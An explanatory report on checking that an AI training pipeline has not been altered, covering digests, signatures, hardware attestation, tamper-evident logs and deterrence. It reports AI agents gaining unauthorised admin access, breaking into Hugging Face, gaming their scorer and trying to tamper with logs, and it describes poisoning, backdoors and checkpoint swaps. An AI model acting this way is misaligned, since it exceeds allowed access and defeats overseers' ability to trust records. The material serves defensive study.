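# Checking That an AI Training Pipeline Has Not Been Altered, and What Operators' Statements Can Establish

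## What a training pipeline is and what it means for it to be unaltered

A training pipeline is everything that turns data into a finished AI model: the datasets, the code, the settings, the programs that grade the model's work, the machines, and the steps that connect them. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers through hundreds of thousands of small adjustments. Nobody can tell from the finished weights which data or settings were used, so finding out how a model was made requires examining the pipeline.

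The operator is the organisation that runs the pipeline, including its staff and the AI agents that work for it. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, with access to tools and computers. The verifier is whoever checks the operator's claims, such as a colleague from another team, a hired auditor or a regulator. The verifier hopes to rule out unapproved alterations, which are changes to the pipeline, deliberate or accidental, that the agreed approval process did not authorise.

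### One run from start to finish

Commercial developers publish little about their training runs, so an open one is easier to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built a family of language models. The institute also released the data, code and intermediate files. Training the larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The run was modest by frontier standards, but its stages were the usual ones.

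The pipeline starts with text. The institute removed duplicates from web pages, academic PDFs and computer code, and drew a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. Many people can change the data at this stage. Data engineers can edit the filters, and suppliers can change what they deliver. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a vendor may alter its cleaning procedure without issuing a new version number. Even a different retry rule in the download software can change the make-up of a dataset. Anyone who can publish a web page also has some ability to change the data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, in models of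 up to 13 billion parameters.

Pre-training comes next. The model predicts each next token in the mix, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. At about 8 million tokens per update, the larger model's 5.5 trillion tokens required well over half a million updates. Researchers and cluster administrators can change the training code, the order of the data, or a setting such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Outside developers write the software that the training code depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical stack of 48 open-source projects and found 11,508 packages underneath it, with roughly 392 million lines of code in all. They note that an update to a GPU driver can change how training converges.

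A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimizer's state, so that it can resume after a crash. Later stages start from whatever checkpoint file is in storage, so anyone who can write to that storage can train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it in. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about this attack than about direct edits to the weights, because crude edits tend to show up as a sudden jump in the model's error.

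Olmo 3 then went through two shorter stages of the same kind, the first on material rich in maths and code and the second on long documents. In the first, the team trained two copies side by side and merged their weights, a step that involves no training but produces a different model.

Fine-tuning turns this base model into one that answers questions. The team trained it on example answers, many written by other models, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. At most companies such data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne think this data is probably also vetted less than web data, since companies expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the risk from staff. Annotators and contractors can change what this data contains, and so, in effect, can any model that generates examples.

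In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a maths problem, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a stored one. If those lines are changed, the model learns something else, even if the tasks and the training code stay the same. The people who write graders can make such a change. The model may be able to as well if its working environment is poorly isolated, because it runs code and uses tools at this stage. OpenAI counts its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs among its highest-risk workloads because they can put a capable model in reach of sensitive systems and networks.

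Developers evaluate models between the training stages as well as at the end. The Olmo team, for example, tried four learning rates in fine-tuning and used test results to choose what to carry forward. Anyone who can edit a test or a pass mark can therefore change which model the operator ships without editing any weights.

When operators release a model, they often compress its weights to make it cheaper to run, which can change its answers without changing its name. Deployment engineers, and the automated systems that hold their passwords, can also redirect users to another version.

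Other pipelines have different stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model with a published checkpoint for each of six stages. The last stage includes learning from several "teacher" models, which are inputs just as the datasets are, so a list of inputs that omitted them would be incomplete. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for developers' disclosures, provides a workable rule for where one stage ends. As reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), it defines a stage as "each identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model".

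### Integrity, and what it leaves out

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They take the term from information security, where it is used alongside confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system keeps running). An engineer who secretly edits a grader breaches integrity without revealing any secrets, while a thief who copies the weights breaches only confidentiality. In practice, proving integrity can also conflict with confidentiality, because the simplest way to prove that nothing changed is to show the verifier everything, and operators have commercial and security reasons to refuse.

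Whether a pipeline is unaltered is a separate question from whether the model it produces is safe. Suppose the operator approves a grader that rewards a coding model whenever its program passes the tests, and the model learns to write programs that detect the tests and cheat. The pipeline is unaltered, since every file is the approved file and every step ran as planned, but the model is bad. An alteration can also improve a model, as when an engineer fixes a real bug without asking anyone. A good check should still find that change, because it was not approved.

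Poisoned web pages are hard to classify under this distinction. Banerjee and Aarne reasonably treat them as an attack on integrity, since someone has tampered with what the model learns. But if the approved crawler fetched the page and the approved filter let it through, comparing the run with its approved record will show nothing wrong, so someone has to inspect the data itself to detect the poisoning.

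The approval process also matters. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. If one person can approve any change alone, a statement that every change was approved provides very little assurance, even if it is true.

### Pipelines change all the time

An operator can't always write down the whole plan on day one for the verifier to compare with the finished run. The Olmo 3 run would have failed that comparison several times. The team planned the smaller model's learning-rate schedule for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half to cover 5.93 trillion. They cut the larger model's schedule short at 5.5 trillion tokens, so its learning rate ended at 0.0000621 instead of the planned 0.00006. Crashes forced restarts, and instability delayed the reinforcement-learning stage by at least a day. After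 the release, the team continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

None of this is suspicious, since large models are normally trained this way. But record-keeping software commonly assumes that a task is fully specified before it starts, which is inherently untrue of training. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training runs, observes that SciLedger, an earlier system for tamper-evident scientific records, can guarantee a task's history only if that assumption holds. A verifier should therefore check whether someone with the authority to do so approved each change, and whether a record of it exists.

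The record has to be detailed. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), it should cover the data, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and the run's times, logs and outputs. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes experiments that continue the training of an earlier Olmo model. It specifies 576 data files in the order that random seed 42 produces, a fine-tuning dataset at version d91a0785, and a checkpoint loaded with its optimizer state but with the update counter reset to zero. Someone who loaded the same checkpoint but forgot to reset the counter could be running a different experiment.

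### Digest, signature and commitment

The version code d91a0785 is the beginning of a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character digest however long the file is. The digest of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the H changes that to 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody should be able to find two different files with the same digest, so a verifier who holds the digest of the approved dataset can tell whether the operator used that exact dataset.

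A digest can show whether a file matches the expected one, but not how large any difference is or where the file came from. This is a serious limit for checkpoints. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that a checkpoint's digest authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it. The verifier also cannot work out in advance what the digest should be. The weights change with every update, and two runs of the same procedure generally end in slightly different numbers because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order.

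A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Suppose an engineer signs the line "learning rate 0.0003, approved 4 May". Software combines the line with the engineer's secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the line and signature belong together. If someone changes 0.0003 to 0.003, the check fails. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the usual standard of security, which is that an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature for a new one. But an attacker who controls the build system may not need to forge a signature. Early in 2026, intruders got into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models, and published a version with a hidden backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus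 explain that a compromised build system can put valid signatures on malicious code, because the legitimate system did produce that code.

A commitment lets an operator fix a choice now and reveal it later. For example, to fix the random seed before a run but keep it private, the operator publishes the digest of "seed 42" followed by a long random string. After the run, it reveals the seed and the string, and the verifier recalculates the digest and checks it against the published one. Balan and colleagues name the two properties that make this work. The commitment is hiding, which means the published digest reveals nothing about the seed, and binding, which means the operator cannot later reveal a different seed that matches the digest. Hiding depends on the random string, because without it anyone could find the seed by calculating the digests of "seed 1", "seed 2" and so on until one matched.

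*AIBoMGen* (2026) shows how an operator and a verifier might use such tools. In this system, an engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and receives the trained model with a signed inventory of what went into it. The verifier then checks the signatures and digests. This check is quick, but its value depends on the system having recorded the right information.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

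The word "attestation" often causes confusion in this field. In ordinary and legal use, it means a statement by a person or company, such as "we trained this model only on the datasets in the attached list". A plainer name for this is an operator statement. It can cover anything the operator chooses to say, but it is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge and honesty.

In hardware attestation, a chip uses an internal key to sign a report about the software loaded on it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, current chips can give evidence that the expected code and model are running. The verifier need not take the operator's word for this, but must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and their handling of the keys. The signed report identifies the software but does not show whether the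 training data was good or whether anyone approved the settings. The workshop focused on finished models in use and left evidence about training mostly to future research.

Software engineers also tend to call any signed, machine-readable record an attestation, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses the word this way. If the operator's own software writes the record and the operator's own key signs it, the record is still an operator statement. The signature protects the record from later editing but does not show that it is true.

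### When the pipeline runs itself

All of this is harder when agents run the pipeline for weeks at a time, partly because fewer people are watching. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that limited internal use of one such model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. Automated monitoring can replace human observers, but only where someone has turned it on, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring had not covered all of its training runs.

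Changes also accumulate. If agents make twenty small changes a day to settings, filters and graders, they will have made 1,800 after ninety days. A reviewer who spent fifteen minutes on each would need 450 hours, and would still have to consider how the changes combine, since two harmless edits can be harmful together. An operator under time pressure will be tempted to let agents approve one another's work.

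The worst difficulty is that the agents doing the work may also write the records, and agents with enough access could change them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster, and that early warning signs had gone without a proper response for weeks. With ordinary software, a verifier who distrusts the build log can, in principle, rebuild the program and compare the two versions. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this check is unavailable for training because a repeat run will not reproduce the same weights, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

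## Choosing the claim to verify and the tampering to guard against

"The pipeline is intact" is too vague to check. Before looking at any evidence, a verifier has to replace it with narrower claims that evidence could contradict. The verifier also has to decide whose tampering to look for and how small a change would matter.

### Five claims to test

For a training run, the claims can be that the operator used this data and no other, this code, these settings, this order of steps and these weights. The record that *Attesting LLM Pipelines* calls for breaks down into six training claims, which show how specific each one has to be:

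- Data lineage: the version or digest of each dataset, and the rule for sampling from it.
- Code lineage: the training scripts and configuration files, down to the exact revision.
- Environment: the versions of the software libraries and of the system image underneath them.
- Settings: the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size (how much data goes into each update) and the random seeds.
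- Compute context: the type of chip and the versions of its driver and tools.
- Run metadata: the start and end times, and the digests of the logs and of the files that the run produced.

The operator signs these claims and ties them to the digest of the model file, so nobody can attach a true statement about one model to another. Six release claims cover the model after training. They give its name and digest, its file format (some formats can run hidden code when someone loads them), any bundled code, malware scan results, basic test results, and the permissions the model needs. This is still a design, with a test plan but no results.

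A list of what went into a training run doesn't prove that nothing else did. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore requires the operator to account for every update. The software records the data used in each update and a fingerprint of the weights before and after it. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the one at the start of the next. If the chain begins at agreed weights, ends at the released model, and follows from the declared data and code at every step, the operator could not have trained the model on anything else. A verifier can then check whether the run included a particular document, such as a question from a public test. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. To keep it fast, they use a scrambled checking program that runs on the operator's own machines, and they assume that the operator cannot alter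 or imitate it.

The other claims depend on the starting weights and the order of the data, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. An operator who can choose the starting weights can present the finished model as the random starting point and declare a run that did almost nothing. An operator who controls the order can also push the weights in a chosen direction by carefully reordering ordinary examples. The paper proposes calculating the random seed from the digests of all the training examples plus a short random number, and using that seed to set both the starting weights and the order. Changing one bit of one example then produces a completely different order, so the operator cannot tailor the examples and the order to each other.

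This remedy requires the data to exist before training starts, so it cannot be used for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. In that case, a verifier has to rely instead on claims about the tasks, the graders and the code that generated the data.

Choi and colleagues also define a good test of such a claim as one that an honest operator passes with high probability and an operator who names the wrong dataset fails with high probability. The test needs both conditions because a repeated run does not give exactly the same numbers. A verifier who allows too little difference between runs will fail honest operators, and one who allows too much will pass small alterations.

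### What an alteration can do

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, slower or less reliable, and ordinary performance tests usually reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. In its mildest form, subversion gives the model a consistent political bias, which evaluators can find by asking about the same topics many times.

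A backdoor is harder to find because tests may never set it off. For example, a coding model might write insecure code only when it recognises a government project. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger. It works towards the attacker's goals in many situations and adapts to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of this but might be in the near future.

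An attacker can achieve any of these by swapping the weights. Every claim about data, code and settings can then be true of the run the operator carried out, even though the model in use came from a different run. The weights therefore need their own claim at every point where one stage or team hands them to the next.

### Who might make one

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and the means to recruit staff, although they risk diplomatic damage and retaliation if someone traces the attack to them. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely. Insiders already have access and know where the monitoring is weak, but they can face criminal prosecution.

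Executives are insiders who can influence the internal reviews that would otherwise expose them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. The operator may therefore be the attacker, so evidence that only management has handled is weak. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and the weights, and their actions attract less notice.

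Misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, could tamper with the training of their successors. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably lacked the ability to do this. The threat became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored them, and tried to tamper with logs. They were trying to get better test scores, not to alter a successor's training, but a verifier also has to guard against altered logs.

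Terrorist groups, last on the list, have less money and skill, which mostly limits them to crude poisoning of public datasets. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because they see little profit in such attacks. That judgment now looks doubtful, because *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned web text can produce an agent that runs an outsider's commands on a user's computer, and criminals already make money from that kind of access.

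Many unapproved alterations will be accidental. According to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*, OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models it later released, although its policy was not to penalise such reasoning. A faulty chip can also return a wrong number without an error message. Accidents are easier to find than attacks because nobody is hiding them. But they can produce the same mismatched digest or unexpected checkpoint that tampering would, so the operator and verifier need to agree in advance on how they will investigate such a result.

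### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

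The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the phrase. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant visibly worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

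The experiment is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and nobody knows whether the number stays constant above 13 billion parameters. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, but the team did not check whether the gibberish backdoor would survive later fine-tuning. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part, points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data.

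Later work on fine-tuning has produced mixed results. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and worked better in larger models. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. The poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general benchmarks.

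*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is more reassuring. In its experiments, models learned to prefer one name over another from comments planted in public discussions. After fine-tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this effect, but models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A plausible explanation for the difference is that fine-tuning reshapes a model's everyday answers but contains nothing to correct its response to a rare trigger. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

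Sabotage through data appears to need much more poison than a backdoor does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupt share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They had to use larger shares than backdoor studies do. This kind of sabotage also lowers the model's quality, which others can notice.

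The backdoor results matter most to a verifier because they show how small a dangerous alteration can be. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 690,000 updates. Nobody has tested whether 420,000 poisoned tokens would be enough to backdoor a model like that, but if they were, they would make up one token in 13 million, and the 250 documents would appear in at most one update in 2,750. A verifier who confirmed the mix of training data to within 1% would learn nothing about such an attack.

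Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect small additions of data, including those that plant backdoors. Liu and Sharma report that re-checking only 1% of updates is nearly certain to detect changes the size of a poisoning attack, but they spread the changes evenly over the run, which an attacker might not do. Digests help only if the poisoned data was added after someone approved the dataset.

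The verifier should specify the smallest alteration that matters for each claim separately, because some dangerous alterations involve no training data. It might be a few hundred documents for the data, an edit to one line for the graders, and the replacement of one checkpoint file for the weights.

### When a modest chance of detection is enough

Finding every tiny change with certainty would take a great deal of resources, and against some attackers it is unnecessary. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell proposed a model of an attacker who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They argued that this model describes many companies, institutions and politicians better than the usual assumptions that people either follow the rules while snooping or cheat regardless of the consequences.

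In their model, a procedure is secure if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. For example, suppose one party must supply a scrambled program that the other cannot read. It supplies ten copies, and the other party picks nine at random to unscramble and inspect. If the supplier has tampered with one copy, it succeeds only if that copy is the one not inspected, so the deterrence factor is 9/10.

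The threat of detection deters cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain. Suppose an operator has promised to leave a set of medical records out of its training data. Using them would be worth $10 million, but the operator would lose contracts worth $200 million if the verifier proved it had used them. Any chance of detection above 5% should then deter the operator from cheating. At 10%, the expected loss is $20 million, twice the gain.

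This result is sensitive to the numbers. If the operator blames a software fault and the verifier accepts that excuse three times out of four, the effective chance falls from 10% to 2.5%. The expected cost is then $5 million, so cheating becomes profitable. If a state valued a backdoor in the same model at $5 billion and expected to lose only $200 million, even certain detection would not deter it.

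Aumann and Lindell count the chance of detection per attempt to cheat, because someone who cheats only one time in a hundred cannot be caught more than one time in a hundred overall. For training, it should be the chance of catching the smallest alteration that would bring the gain the cheater wants, because a check that finds a large undeclared dataset half the time may almost never find 250 undeclared documents.

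Deterrence works best against operators, executives and staff, who have a lot to lose, and against states that fear exposure. It may not work on a terrorist group that wants publicity, or on an AI agent that does not care about being retrained. It does not prevent accidents. Relying on deterrence also allows some cheating to succeed, which is a serious weakness if one backdoored model could do great harm. In those cases the verifier needs a high chance of finding the alteration before anyone uses the model.

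The table below matches each claim with evidence that could support it and an attacker who could get past that evidence. Replay means re-running a stretch of training from a checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next recorded checkpoint. A tamper-evident log is a record in which changes to earlier entries are detectable. The last row adds a claim about the released model, because someone could also swap the model after training.

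| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Attacker this evidence cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| This data and no other | Digests of the approved datasets, and a record that accounts for every update | A state or terrorist group whose poisoned web pages passed the approved filter |
| This code, including the graders | Digests of the approved code, and hardware attestation of the software loaded | A state that planted a flaw in an outside package before the operator approved it |
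| These settings | A signed settings file, and replay of sampled stretches | An executive who can approve a harmful setting alone |
| This order of steps | A seed calculated from the data's digests, and checkpoints entered in a tamper-evident log during the run | A misaligned agent that controls the software that writes the entries |
| These weights, at the start and at every handover | Signed digests of the checkpoints | An insider who poisons the model before anyone signs it |
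| This model in use | Hardware attestation that the approved weights are running | A state that has compromised the chip's manufacturer or its keys |

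## Recording the starting state and every approved change in a tamper-evident log

Some of the evidence in that table has to exist before anyone asks for it. An operator can create it by listing everything that goes into the run in a manifest, signing the manifest, requiring a second person to approve each later change, signing each checkpoint, and adding all of these records to a tamper-evident log as the run proceeds.

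Software companies already use most of these methods, but AI developers mostly do not. At an open-source security event in October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026), who work on security at Dell, listed four gaps in current practice: fragmented records of where models come from, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned model files, and pipeline histories that someone could alter without leaving a trace.

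### The manifest

A manifest is a signed list of digests of everything that goes into a training run: the data, code, software environment, settings and initial weights.

A single digest of the whole dataset would show that something had changed but not what. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a separate digest for each training example, calculated from its identifier, label and files. Software then combines these into one digest for the dataset, using a Merkle tree (explained below). Flipping a single label changes the combined digest. The training program recalculates the combined digest before loading any data and stops if it does not match the signed digest.

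In *AcroMELD* (2026), a small team trains a model to recover fillable forms from PDFs. The team uses one digest to cover its Python code, shell scripts, configuration files and the files that fix the version of each outside package. It also records the resolved configuration, meaning the settings after the software has filled in every default. A new version of a library can change a default without anyone editing the settings file.

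A manifest is complete when someone else could use it to work out exactly what should happen at any update. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training done by an outside provider, therefore fixes the optimizer settings, random seeds, preprocessing, data order, numerical precision and stopping condition.

For a new model, the manifest can include a digest of the initial weights file. For a later stage, it should include the digest of the checkpoint carried over from the previous stage and the digests of any teacher models.

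To allow for changing plans, *SciCheck* lets researchers experiment freely and then post a full specification, called a blueprint, for each run they want verified. Each blueprint covers only one attempt, so if the verifier rejects the run, the researchers post a new blueprint. The ledger keeps both the rejected blueprint and the verdict. A verifier can therefore see how many attempts were rejected before one was accepted, but not the private experiments that led to the accepted run.

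### A second signature for every change

Each change record should contain the manifest's digest before and after the change, the reason for the change, and the update at which it takes effect. The engineer who proposes the change signs this record, and a reviewer then signs the same bytes. If the reviewer signed only a summary such as "fix to file 112", the engineer could attach that approval to a different fix.

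A name in a record does not prove who made a change. In 2021, attackers got into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious changes under the names of trusted maintainers. Neither change carried a maintainer's signature, which a check would have shown.

A required reviewer can still miss a problem. As an experiment, university researchers submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, and reviewers caught most but not all of them. Two people can also collude, or one can approve whatever the other sends. The second signature mainly stops one person, or someone with one stolen key, from changing the pipeline alone.

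Some events should be logged but not need approval, such as an automatic restart from the latest checkpoint under the same manifest after a machine fails. An emergency fix may have to go in before a reviewer is available, in which case the log should show that the approval came after the change. The list of people who may approve changes needs the same protection as the training code, because an executive who can quietly add a compliant reviewer to it can get any change approved.

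Software has to enforce the rule. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a gate in front of every trusted environment. The gate checks the signatures and evidence for each incoming file, then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the decision. A file with missing evidence stays in quarantine until a person deals with it. The proposal does not yet include measurements of how often the gate would delay legitimate work.

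OpenAI has begun to require safety reviews of whole training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to 卜's Chinese news report on these guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The guidelines also call for storing agents' transcripts from training and testing so that they cannot be altered. Reviewers judging whether a whole run is safe are unlikely to notice an edit to one line of a grader, so an operator also needs approval of individual changes.

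### Signing checkpoints

Each checkpoint gets its own record, which should contain the checkpoint's digest, the update number, the digest of the manifest in force, and the digest of the checkpoint that the run started or continued from. A verifier can then trace the run back from the released model to the initial weights.

The digest has to cover everything a restart would load, not just the weights. *AcroMELD* saves the state of the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the random-number generators with every checkpoint, along with the digests from its manifest.

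Calculating the digests takes time. If a model has 32 billion weights and a checkpoint takes 12 bytes for each, including the optimizer's state, the checkpoint is 384 gigabytes. A processor that can digest one gigabyte a second needs over six minutes for it. Splitting the file into pieces and combining their digests lets many processors share the work, so this need not delay training. Storing the checkpoints can be a bigger problem. *SciCheck* commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data with a single digest, then keeps only those the verifier selects for checking. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint, although the models had at most 500,000 weights.

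The last record should be the digest of the released model, and operators should publish it. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that frontier models currently have no such identifier, so today's "Model 4.5" may be a different model from tomorrow's. Tang proposes making a digest part of each model's name.

### in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore

Three open-source projects provide much of what an operator needs for these records.

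in-toto ties the steps of a process together. The project's owner signs a plan listing the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files each may take in and produce. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record of the files' digests before and after it. A verifier can check that the files that left data cleaning are the ones that entered training, and that the right person or machine signed for each step.

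SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded set of security requirements, with a standard format for recording how a build system produced a file. Such a record would have helped users of Webmin, a server administration tool, when attackers altered its build system to use source files that did not match the official ones. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track covering how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). The track's second level concerns the history of changes, the third requires continuous enforcement of an organisation's controls, and the fourth requires two-person review.

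Sigstore makes signing easier. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new key to that account. The developer's software signs the file and discards the key, and a public log called Rekor keeps the signature. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the account can still sign.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* notes that SLSA and Sigstore were built for ordinary software and largely don't cover where training data came from or how a model developed. Two prototypes are meant to address this.

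### What Atlas and AIBoMGen record

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that follows a model from data preparation to deployment. A monitoring program runs beside each stage, where it records the digests of all input and output files and tracks changes to the data, settings and weights. At the end of the stage, it signs a record of what happened, using a key that the processor generates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's owner. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through every stage. The records go into an extended version of Rekor.

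Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two small language models. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from generating the records. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. They call these tests preliminary and leave training across many machines to future work. The prototype's protection also did not fully extend to GPUs, which do nearly all the computation in a large run.

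Atlas also assumes that whoever runs the log is honest. Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors to run some of these logs, which is reasonable when a vendor wants to catch a dishonest cloud provider. But a verifier who suspects the vendor needs an independent log or the outside co-signers described below.

*AIBoMGen*, from Ghent University, does not need special hardware. The training platform acts as a neutral observer, and engineers cannot run their own code on it. For every job, the platform records the digests of the dataset, base model, settings, software container and outputs in a signed in-toto record. AIBoMGen's inventory uses a standard format that other tools can read.

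Producing the inventory took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3% of the shortest run and under 0.2% of the longest. The team used small models and datasets on one consumer-grade machine, so these times will not apply to a large pipeline, which has far more data to process. The more useful result is that the time needed did not grow with the length of training.

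But the platform supports only pre-approved workflows for simple classification and regression tasks, so a frontier laboratory whose researchers rewrite their training code every week could not use it. One key signs everything, so anyone who stole it could forge any record. A flaw in the platform's code might also let a job run without any record. The team suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, which would at least keep the key from the operator.

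### How a log exposes an edited or deleted entry

A signed record is still easy to lose. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that people can remove, edit or regenerate ordinary training logs after a run without leaving evidence.

A hash chain is the simplest way to make the log tamper-evident. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Suppose entry 3 records a learning rate of 0.0003 and has the digest 9b41, which entry 4 includes (the digests here are invented and much shorter than real ones). If someone changes the learning rate to 0.003, the digest of entry 3 becomes e07c, which no longer matches the value in entry 4. They can update entry 4 to match, but that changes its digest, so they must also update entry 5 and every entry after it. Deleting entry 3 breaks the chain in the same way.

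An editor who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later one in moments. The new chain will be consistent, but its last digest, called the head, will be different. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a consistent chain with a different head. A hash chain therefore exposes tampering only to someone who kept an earlier head where the editor could not reach it.

Checking one old entry against the head of a chain means recalculating every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. For a log of eight entries, it works as follows:

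1. Calculate the digest of each entry, giving D1 to D8.
2. Join the digests in pairs and calculate the digest of each pair, giving D12, D34, D56 and D78.
3. Do the same again, giving D1234 and D5678.
4. Calculate the digest of those two together. This is the root, and it depends on every entry.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the digests D4, D12 and D5678. The verifier calculates D3 from the entry, then D34, D1234 and finally the root, and compares that root with the published one. A proof needs three digests for a log of eight entries and twenty (640 bytes with SHA-256) for a log of a million.

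The tree can also prove that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the verifier kept the root, D1234, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight entries, the operator supplies D5678, and the verifier calculates the digest of D1234 and D5678 together. If it equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If someone had edited entry 3, the operator would have calculated the new root from a different digest of the first four entries. To pass the check, the operator would then have to find two different inputs with the same digest, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible.

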